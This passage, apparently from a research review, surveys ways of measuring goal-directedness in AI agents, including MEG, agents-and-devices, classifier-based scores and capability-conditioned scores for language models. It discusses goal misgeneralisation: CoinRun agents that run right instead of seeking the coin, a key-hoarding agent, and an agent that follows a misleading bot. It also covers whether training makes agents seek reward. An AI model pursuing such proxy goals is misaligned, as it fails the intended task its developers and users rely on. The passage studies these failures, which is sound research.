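The solution is β ≈ 0.42. At that value the model agent gets the large choice right 98.5% of the time and the small one only 60%.

| | Real agent correct | Model agent correct | Gain over guessing (nats) | Gain of a perfect predictor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice worth 10 | 95% | 98.5% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Choice worth 1 | 95% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
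| Total | | | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The agent reliably pursues both parts of its known objective, but its MEG is 0.64 nats, while a perfect predictor would gain 0.99. Nearly all the loss comes from the small choice, which the agent gets right far more often than the model predicts. An agent that actually got the small choice right only 60% of the time, and the large one 98.5%, would also score 0.64.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose one choice is worth 100 and twenty others are worth 1 each, and the agent again gets every choice right 95% of the time. To match this agent's average reward, the model agent must get the large choice right almost always and the small ones right 70% of the time. It therefore gives very low probability to the real agent's occasional mistake on the large choice, which sharply lowers the score. The 5% error rate reduces MEG by 84%, from the 14.6 nats a faultless agent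 would score to 2.3 nats. A perfect predictor of the real agent would gain 10.4 nats.

CliffWorld has some of the same structure, since a slip beside the cliff costs more than a slip in the open. But nobody has shown that mismatched errors caused the fall there, and there is some reason to doubt that they explain all of it. MacDermott and colleagues leave the length of a run to their code, but the scores put a limit on it. With four moves to choose from, each decision can add at most 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 takes at least 28 decisions. Crossing the grid takes about a dozen. A good agent must therefore spend more than half of the run on the goal square, collecting +10 a step. (A tutorial for imitation, the software library whose algorithm MacDermott and colleagues adapted, uses runs of 40 steps on a narrower CliffWorld.)

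The noisy agent scores 2.4 nats. This means that the best-fitting model agent, which earns the same expected utility as the noisy agent, differs from random wandering by only 2.4 nats over the whole run. A difference that small can make an outcome that occurs on 5% of random runs occur on at most 90%. An agent wandering at random would seldom reach the far corner early enough to spend most of the run there, while an agent that takes the best move nine times in ten should do so on most runs.

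The noise may impair the agent more than it appears to, the two experiments may have used different settings, or the search for β may have stopped too early. Comparisons within each table are therefore safer than comparisons between tables. The safest finding about the noisy agents is that, at ε = 0.1, a fitted utility function scores over ten times as high as the real reward.

### Agents and devices

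A measure with a different model of error would suit the ε-greedy agents better. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) assume that a goal-seeker takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, however much reward the mistake loses. With ε = 0.05, this model would perfectly predict the agent with two choices.

They describe an agent by the function it optimises and a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and explain the difference with three examples from Dennett. Newton's laws are a simpler way to predict a falling stone than a desire to reach the ground, because the desire doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program,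 only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

To make this precise, Orseau and colleagues build one large collection of device models and another of agent models, and give each collection a prior probability of one half. Let M_d be the average probability that the device models assign to the observed actions, and M_g the average that the agent models assign to them. Bayes' rule then gives

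P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and a triangle moves through it one square at a time. A device model chooses the next move based on what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. There are 24 combinations of the two and four possible moves for each, which allows 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, different rules. The device collection starts without favouring any rule and learns from the run itself. The first time a combination occurs, the collection gives each move a probability of 1/4. The second time, it gives a probability of 2/5 to the move the triangle made the first time. In an agent model, the triangle's goal is one of the four balloons, and it takes the best route there except for errors at some rate ε. The agent collection therefore has to learn only the balloon and the error rate.

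The table gives −ln M for each collection, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing from one balloon to another on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
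| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

These verdicts match what most people would say about the paths, but the probabilities do not measure how strongly the triangle pursues a balloon. The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent, while the wasteful route to the blue balloon gives odds of almost 100,000 to 1 because it is longer and so provides more evidence. MEG also adds up evidence over decisions, but its result measures how well one goal predicts the behaviour, whereas these probabilities measure confidence that the triangle is an agent.

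The random path shows another limit of comparing only two explanations. Guessing each of the 100 moves with probability 1/4 gives a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is lower (better) than that of either collection. The posterior probabilities of the two collections still had to sum to 1, and "device" received 92%.

The answer also depends on which models Orseau and colleagues put in each collection. For the path that changes direction, they used agent models that may switch from one balloon to another at any step, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on. With switching, the calculation favours the agent explanation by 34 nats. Without it, the agent collection's score for the same path is 92.1 (lower is better), and the calculation favours the device explanation by 28 nats. In another case, the triangle turns whenever it meets a wall, and the calculation favours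 a device. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but the only goals on their list were the four balloons, so the calculation did not test wall avoidance as a goal.

If the collection of devices includes every possible computer program, it includes programs that plan a route to a balloon. The description of an agent as a device is then longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs to restore the difference. They note that almost everything may then look like an agent, because the agent models are not penalised for planning, and they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They call the final probability subjective and say that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

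The experiment is a fairly weak test on known objectives. The experimenters could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, and they chose paths that would illustrate the method. They knew the triangle's "goal" only in the sense that they knew what the path was supposed to look like.

### Policies labelled by how they were sampled

Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* also compares two explanations, but it uses thousands of policies generated by three known procedures. The first picks an action at random for every state. The second assigns a random reward between −1 and 1 to every transition and computes an optimal or nearly optimal policy for that reward. The third does the same with a sparse reward, which is zero or close to zero almost everywhere, on the reasoning that an agent with few rewarded places has to look further ahead.

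The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a ratio of likelihoods. With random rewards and random policies as the two procedures, it is

G(π) = P(π | computed for a random reward) / P(π | picked at random)

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in the same state. The chance of picking any particular one at random is 1 in 1,048,576. If a policy is the computed answer for 1 in 100,000 random rewards, its score is the ratio of these two probabilities, about 10.

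The probability in the numerator is hard to calculate, because that would mean going through all the possible rewards, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio indirectly. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two procedures, label each policy with its procedure and train a classifier to guess the labels. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, then G = p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, and one with p = 0.5, where the classifier cannot tell which procedure produced it, scores 1.

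This score is high for policies that are optimal for many rewards, and it does not take into account which reward a particular agent was computed to maximise. An agent that pursues one unusual objective perfectly can score low, because few other rewards would have produced the same policy. MEG would give that agent a high score if it were computed with the right utility function.

### Self-loops in random worlds

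For their main test, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action led to a definite next state, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the agent where it is. They chose a random number of transitions to reward, computed optimal policies for half of the MDPs and assigned random policies to the other half.

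Xu and Rivera then gave classifiers different features of each policy. The most useful was whether the policy stays in a self-loop, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and then by how long the policy takes to enter a repeating cycle. Combining these features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. Policies computed for a reward tended to have fewer self-loops and to keep more states within reach. Xu and Rivera connect this with mathematical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies in many environments tend to keep many options available.

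Counting self-loops is a good way to tell optimal policies from random ones. If one action in four is a self-loop, a random policy stays put in about 2.5 of the 10 states. An optimal policy stays put only where staying yields a higher return than going anywhere else, which is true of few states when rewards are random. But the count would misclassify an agent whose objective is to stay where it is, such as a guard whose goal requires a self-loop at its post.

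The result also depends on how transitions work in the worlds. When Xu and Rivera made the transitions random, so that each action could lead to many different states, policies computed for random rewards became almost impossible to tell from random policies. They computed the best policy for each of 10,000 random rewards in one such world. The most common policy appeared between one and three times, and making the rewards sparser did not change this. Random worlds with deterministic transitions but no guaranteed self-loops gave a similar, slightly weaker result. In such worlds, G is close to 1 for nearly every policy, including those that are optimal for a known reward. Xu and Rivera's classifiers also failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, even in the worlds with self-loops.

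### The taxi test

Taxi is a standard exercise from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning environments. A taxi drives around a small map, picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. It has 500 states and 6 actions. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on random dense rewards and 50 on random sparse rewards, in which 99% of the states had almost no reward. Forty graph neural networks, which can use the connections between states, then learned to tell the two groups apart. With enough training, they did this well.

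Xu and Rivera also tested these classifiers on policies trained on Taxi's ordinary reward, which is +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for every other step. Since this reward is somewhat sparse, they thought the policies might score high on the sparse-against-dense scale. The classifiers instead placed them firmly with the dense-reward policies, however long the training lasted. Xu and Rivera suggest, after the fact, that this is because a taxi can earn the delivery reward only once, whereas an agent with a random sparse reward can find a rewarded state and stay there, collecting the reward repeatedly.

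This suggests that the classifiers relied on how often a policy stays in the same state, and two further tests support that reading. Xu and Rivera took trained Taxi policies and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. By John Wentworth's definition of coherence, which they adopt, the altered policies were no longer consistent with any long-term plan. The classifiers rated them about as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera then swapped the actions in pairs, exchanging north with south, east with west and picking up with dropping off. This reversed every driving move, but a policy that had stayed in a state still stayed there. The ratings again did not change.

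Xu and Rivera call this strong evidence that their classifiers were measuring something other than Wentworth's coherence, such as how often an agent stays put. They also question whether his definition is the right standard, because ordinary training on Taxi moved a policy's estimated values further from the pattern the definition requires. That is a fair reason to doubt the definition, but it does little to defend the classifiers, because a useful measure of goal pursuit should change when someone reverses every turn of the steering wheel.

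Other results varied with the details of training. Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. Xu and Rivera expected policies that use it to receive high ratings, because people often cite it as a model of goal-directed thinking. The classifiers rated these policies about the same as the Taxi policies they were built from, though less confidently. Less accurate classifiers tended to rate the tree-search policies lower. Xu and Rivera describe the Taxi generalisation tests overall as inconclusive.

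### Sparse and dense training of a language model

Xu and Rivera's last experiment applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and the loss measures how far their predictions are from the actual text. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For some copies the loss covered every token in a text, which they treated as equivalent to a dense reward. For others it covered only one or ten randomly chosen tokens, which they treated as equivalent to a sparse reward. They trained a classifier to identify the type of loss from a copy's activations, then tested it on copies fine-tuned on another set of mathematics problems, Orca-Math.

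The classifier ranked the new models in the right order, rating one-token training most sparse, ten-token training next and all-token training least sparse. Its accuracy for the densely trained models was above 70%, and using a different random seed made little difference. So the activations carry some trace of the kind of training that is not specific to one set of problems.

It is much less clear that the trace has anything to do with goals. On average, the loss on one randomly chosen token equals the mean loss over all tokens, so both groups of models were trained towards the same objective, predicting the text of mathematics solutions. They differed in how much information each training step provided, and a classifier could separate them by detecting noisier or less complete learning. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may be picking up features of the fine-tuning process in general,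 and they did not test whether it works on other types of model.

They also tried the one-token classifier on a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another and gives one training signal per text. The classifier labelled it sparse with about 66% accuracy. This model had a different objective from the rest, but the label describes only how often the training signal came and would be the same whichever answers the training favoured.

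## Trained agents whose reward is known but whose goal is not

Training a policy gives a weaker guarantee than computing one. Reinforcement learning raises the reward an agent earns in the situations it meets during training. Two policies that earn the same reward in those situations are equally good by that standard, even if they would act differently elsewhere.

### How a wrong goal survives training

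Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas covers any goal. They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if exactly the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. Suppose that in some situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for the second function does very badly on the first. Then a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues the second function in new situations.

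The lemma shows only that this can happen. It assumes a training method with no bias between agents that do equally well, but real methods have biases. Langosco and colleagues expect those biases to favour proxies, which are goals that correlate with the reward in training but are easier to learn. A proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features than the reward does, or because it gives the agent feedback more often.

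Their game Keys and Chests illustrates the second kind. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

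### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment at the company Aligned AI. They gave the agent the same amount of training, 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This doesn't show that the agent still pursued coins, because a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%. The coin often lies in the path of anything travelling right. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

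A better comparison keeps the agent's skill but hides the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents and tested them with the coin invisible. The agents earned almost the same reward as when they could see the coin, so they were probably hitting it by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it completely would have. The two teams used different training algorithms, and a weak tendency to move towards the coin may have survived in Langosco and colleagues' agent but not in the others.

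Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level by making the wall permeable. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, which fits the ordinary test levels but not this result.

The training algorithm, PPO, also trains a network component called a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues checked its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic gave its highest value just before the agent went through. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted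 that the agent would stop at the wall. This is a reason for caution about treating goals as inner states, because a part of the network that was trained to represent value did not match what the policy pursued.

It is also possible that the agent could not reach coins in unfamiliar places. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, and they provisionally define a capability as something the agent can do well after a little further tuning. Armstrong and colleagues' results indicate that the agent already had much of the skill. Their company's proprietary method derived two candidate rewards from the old levels and unlabelled images of the new ones, and a person picked the right one. After another 100,000 time steps of training on that reward, 0.05% of the original training, the agent got the coin in 71.70%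 of the levels.

### Does training on reward make an agent seek reward?

The examples so far involve proxies for a task, but an agent might also pursue the reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argues against thinking of training as producing such agents. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza.

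The argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the update after an action is

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, α is a step size and G is the total reward that followed the action. The reward enters as a multiplier. A large G makes the action a more likely in state s by strengthening whatever computation produced it. If the agent reached the coin because it was running right, the update strengthens running right. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone to value it, and Turner concludes that deep reinforcement-learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

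The best reply is that the formula is correct but doesn't determine what the network learns. Policy-gradient training can produce a network that runs its own learning or planning procedure, and that procedure may well aim at reward. Such a network would do well in training, especially on varied tasks where it has to work out each time what is rewarded. The distinction between methods that plan and methods that don't applies to the outer training algorithm and doesn't limit what kind of network that algorithm can produce. This reply seems right, and it reduces Turner's conclusion from a prediction about all such agents to a warning against assuming that they seek reward. The question has since become practical for language models.

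One of Shah and colleagues' cases comes close to testing it. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for each correct visit, lost reward for each wrong one, and received its past reward as an observation. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, still steering skilfully around obstacles, but it collected one penalty after another and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

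An agent that sought reward and understood its observations would have stopped following the bot and tried other orders. This agent had the information it needed but did not use it, which supports Turner in this case. But its training partners had never been wrong, so it had little chance to learn to check them against the reward. The agent's developers suggested using a more varied set of partners, which might have taught it to do so.

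### How training shapes the goal

More varied training often helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed within a region around the top right corner, and the agents kept heading for the corner unless that region was quite large.

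*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains theoretically why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so a training method that only approximately maximises average reward may settle on it. The paper proposes minimising the greatest expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best attainable reward and what the agent earns. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, an adversary that looks for levels with high regret will pick those where the cheese is away from the corner. The paper proves that approximately optimising average reward is vulnerable to goal misgeneralisation when such levels are rare enough, and that approximately optimising the minimax objective is robust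 to it. The proof covers agents that come close to the minimax optimum, but it does not guarantee that training will produce them.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the preferences that 108 agents developed in training, whereas much of this work sets up a single failure and studies it. They trained the agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents were trained on one goal, and 96 on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 runs per pair.

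Nothing in training had told the agents what to do with most of these pairs. To see whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

This is the soft-optimal rule for a single choice, with the scores as utilities. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs were used to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, while guessing would be correct for about half. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that no reward had specified. However, an agent that recognised some shapes more easily than others would also produce a consistent ranking, so part of the result may reflect perception.

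The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after an agent trained on a second goal without them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the goals could therefore change the final preferences substantially. A developer who knows only the latest reward doesn't know everything that shaped the agent's goal.

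It is harder to generalise about which features matter most. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so that agent relied more on colour.

### Moving the coin in a MEG test

A small example shows how these failures affect a MEG score. An agent in the middle of a corridor chooses once whether to go left or right. A coin is in view, but the agent goes right 95% of the time, wherever the coin is. An observer tests two utility functions, one that assigns 1 to getting the coin and one that assigns 1 to ending up on the right.

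If the coin is always on the right, both outcomes occur 95% of the time. Each utility function therefore scores

ln 2 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ 0.49 nats

out of a maximum of 0.69. An observer who tested only "coin", because that was the training reward, would report strong pursuit of the coin. The calculation contains no mistake, but these levels cannot separate the two goals.

Now let the coin appear on either side with equal probability. The agent still goes right 95% of the time, so "right" still scores 0.49. It gets the coin half the time, exactly as often as a random agent, so the best-fitting rationality parameter for "coin" is β = 0 and the score is 0. Other placements give scores in between:

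| Levels with the coin on the right | "Right" (nats) | "Coin" (nats) | Sign of β for "coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.49 | positive |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.29 | positive |
| 75% | 0.49 | 0.10 | positive |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0 | zero |
| 25% | 0.49 | 0.10 | negative |
| 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 | negative |

In the last row, the coin is always on the left. The agent gets it one time in twenty, yet "coin" scores 0.49 again because unsigned MEG counts consistent avoidance as goal-directed. Anyone who moved the coin to the opposite end and looked only at the score would conclude that the agent was pursuing it as strongly as before.

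Checking the sign of β removes that error, but if the coin is always on the left, an observer still cannot tell whether the agent is avoiding the coin or going right, because both produce the same behaviour. Placing the coin at random separates the two, since an agent that avoided the coin would go left whenever the coin was on the right. A good test therefore varies the reward and its suspected proxy independently, rather than only reversing the link between them.

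The agent must also be able to see the difference and act on it. If the coin were hidden behind one of two identical doors, even an agent that sought only the coin would find it half the time and score 0. If the coin were visible but required a difficult jump, a low score could reflect a lack of skill. Ordinary CoinRun levels cannot separate the coin from the reward, because the agent gets the reward whenever it touches the coin. Testing for a reward optimizer in Turner's sense therefore requires yet another set of levels, where something other than the coin gives reward and the agent has some way of knowing this.

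Testing goals separately can also make an agent with mixed goals look nearly aimless. Suppose an agent always goes right when the coin is on the right, and chooses at random when the coin is on the left. If the coin is equally likely to be on either side, the agent gets it 75% of the time and goes right 75% of the time, so each goal scores 0.13. A utility function that gives one point for the coin and one for being on the right scores half of ln 2, or 0.35, because it predicts the agent's choice perfectly on half the levels and makes no prediction on the other half, where either choice earns one point.

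Shah and colleagues found a mixture of this kind in a game where agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it still collected some apples.

All of these scores follow from the definition of MEG rather than from experiments. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on computed policies in CliffWorld and left larger experiments for later work. No one appears to have published a run of MEG on deep reinforcement-learning agents at scale, on CoinRun or any comparable game. Such a run would require approximating the soft-optimal policy for a world seen through pixels, which is much harder than computing the exact solution for a grid of 40 squares.

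In the closest thing to such a test, Langosco and colleagues applied the agents-and-devices method to scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path was an agent's, whether the path led to the goal or to the goal's former location. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 0.07. The method therefore distinguished a misdirected agent from a broken one, as Langosco and colleagues intended, but could not by itself distinguish it from a successful one. To do that, an observer also has to ask which goal best explains the path.

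MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal may be one that still predicts behaviour well when circumstances change, while a spurious goal predicts well only on the original levels. In the corridor, "right" passes this test and "coin" fails. In CoinRun, "reach the wall" would have passed when the coin moved but failed when the wall became permeable. Each change rules out only the goals that predict different behaviour under it, so researchers have to think of the rival goal before designing the test.

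### What an observer can recover from behaviour

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions fit a single policy, even if the observer knows how the environment works and that the policy is optimal. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), divide this ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, comes from rewriting a reward without changing which behaviour is optimal, for example by doubling it. Experimental ambiguity arises when the same behaviour is optimal under two rewards in the environments observed so far, but different behaviour would be optimal elsewhere. The coin at the end of the level is an example of experimental ambiguity.

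Amin and Singh prove that an observer can remove experimental ambiguity by choosing the environments. With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments needed grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). A simpler case suggests why so few might be enough. Suppose an agent values its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, and the observer wants to find the value of a third outcome between them. The observer offers a choice between the third outcome for certain and a gamble with an equal chance of the best and the worst. The agent's choice shows which half of the range contains the value. By adjusting the gamble each time, the observer can narrow the value to about a thousandth of the range in ten choices.

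The assumptions are demanding. The agent must behave optimally in every environment and have the same reward in all of them, and the observer must be free to change how actions lead to outcomes. Amin and Singh also give a method for observers with a restricted choice of environments and only a few demonstrations. It chooses each new environment to narrow the set of possible rewards as much as possible. But a trained agent may not be optimal in a world unlike its training levels. The agent that followed the anti-expert was far from optimal for its training reward, so an observer who assumed optimality would have to attribute some other reward to it.

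Without the assumption of optimality, choosing more environments doesn't help identify an agent's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent as a pair of a reward R and a planner p, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. If an observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π but assumes nothing about the planner, then for every reward R there is a planner with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever the reward is.

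One might hope to rule out such contrived pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue that some contrived pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the best immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else
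- a planner that takes the worst immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also argue that any sensible explanation has a counterpart of similar complexity with the planner and reward reversed. For example, a CoinRun agent might aim to reach the right-hand side and plan well, or aim to avoid it and always choose the worst action.

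MEG avoids most of this ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that agents are soft-optimal to some degree, and it excludes the trivial reward for "doing whatever π does" if the observer follows MacDermott and colleagues' advice to leave actions out of the target variables. The reversed pair remains because β can be negative, which is why "coin" scores 0.49 for an agent that runs away from coins. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that researchers cannot derive the assumption about planners from behaviour alone. For trained agents, they could instead draw on their knowledge of the training algorithm and inspection of the network, which are kinds of evidence the theorem does not cover.

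A fixed planner may be wrong, a risk that Skalse and Abate analyse in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They consider an observer who knows the agent's policy exactly and infers a reward that would produce it under an assumed model of behaviour, while the agent actually follows a different model. Assuming strict optimality is not robust to any departure from it. The Boltzmann model, in which the agent favours better actions exponentially but expects to act optimally afterwards, is robust to many kinds of departure. The maximum causal entropy model, which MEG uses, is less robust than the Boltzmann model but more robust than strict optimality.

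With any of these models, a mistake about how the environment works or how much the agent discounts the future can lead to wrong inferences about the agent's reward. Suppose an agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step and can reach either a gem worth 2 in four steps or a coin worth 10 in twenty. The gem is worth 1.31 to it now and the coin 1.22, so it takes the gem. An observer who knows the coin's value but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that the gem is worth more than 8.5.

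*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen threshold. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong value of the rationality parameter β can still recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The ε-greedy agents in CliffWorld departed more seriously from MEG's model, because their errors did not follow the pattern it assumes.

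Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour in new circumstances if the observer knows the agent's utility but not its model of the world. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The observer also sees those effects, including the utility.

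In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients, 40% of whom have a certain level of blood pressure. At that level, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system then moves to patients whose blood pressure is held at that level by a second drug. An observer cannot rule out either choice there, because the drug also fixes the level for people who would not have had it naturally, and the data don't show how the treatments work for them. The 40% who would have had it naturally give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population (0.4 against 0.2). In the system's model, the other 60% could give treatment 0 an advantage of as much as 0.6. The system's expected advantage for treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

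The observer could predict the system's choice if the old and new circumstances overlapped more. If 90% of patients had that blood pressure naturally and the treatments worked as before, the worst case would be 0.45 − 0.10 = +0.35, and the system would certainly choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative beats it in the worst case. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible models, so the observer can predict more. An observer who knows only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any decision.

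All of this assumes that the utility is known, which goal misgeneralisation puts in doubt. Bellot and colleagues show that if the agent may have learned any goal in place of the intended one, its behaviour in training does not limit what it will do in new circumstances. Assuming a link between the two goals narrows the possibilities. If the learned goal is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the intended one is, whatever the treatment and blood pressure, the worst case for treatment 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64, instead of −1 with no assumed link. That bound is still too weak to predict the system's choice, and the 90% has to come from something other than the behaviour, since nobody observes the learned goal directly.

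## Language models given a goal in the prompt

An experimenter can give a language model a goal in the prompt instead of inferring one from its behaviour. If the model then does badly, it may have lacked the ability or failed to use it. Everitt and colleagues designed a measure to separate these two cases. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

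### Performance as a share of ability

The measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

Here R is the return, the total reward earned on the task. The model's own policy is π, π₀ picks actions uniformly at random, and π* is the best policy available to an agent with the model's capabilities. The numerator is how much better the model does than random, and the denominator is how much better it could do if it fully used its capabilities. A GD of 1 means the model fully uses its capabilities, 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative value means it does worse than random. A value above 1 means the experimenters underestimated what the model can do.

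Suppose the task is to choose two blocks out of five and stack them into the tallest possible tower. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. A model builds towers that average 16.5 cm, and its skill at measuring blocks would allow 17.0 cm. Then

GD = (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.75

If the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, with every height equally likely, somebody who knew all the heights exactly would average 17.5 cm. Measured against that standard, the model gets 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of the possible improvement. But two other models could build equally tall towers for quite different reasons:

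| Height the model's abilities allow | Height it builds | Share of the best possible | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 17.0 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 17.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The model in the top row takes poor measurements but does as well as its ability allows. The model in the bottom row could have built the best tower every time but did not. MEG would give all three models the same score for the goal of building a tall tower.

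### From subtasks to a ceiling

Everitt and colleagues estimate how well a model's abilities would let it perform a task, which nobody can observe directly. They break the task into subtasks, test the model on each one alone, and simulate an agent that performs each subtask as well as the model did.

For the tall tower, the only subtask is to estimate the height of a single block. The model can measure the block any number of times before it states an estimate. Each reading is a random number centred on the true height, with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. The researchers record the error in the estimate. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings, averaged them to 9.26 cm and was off by 0.2 cm.

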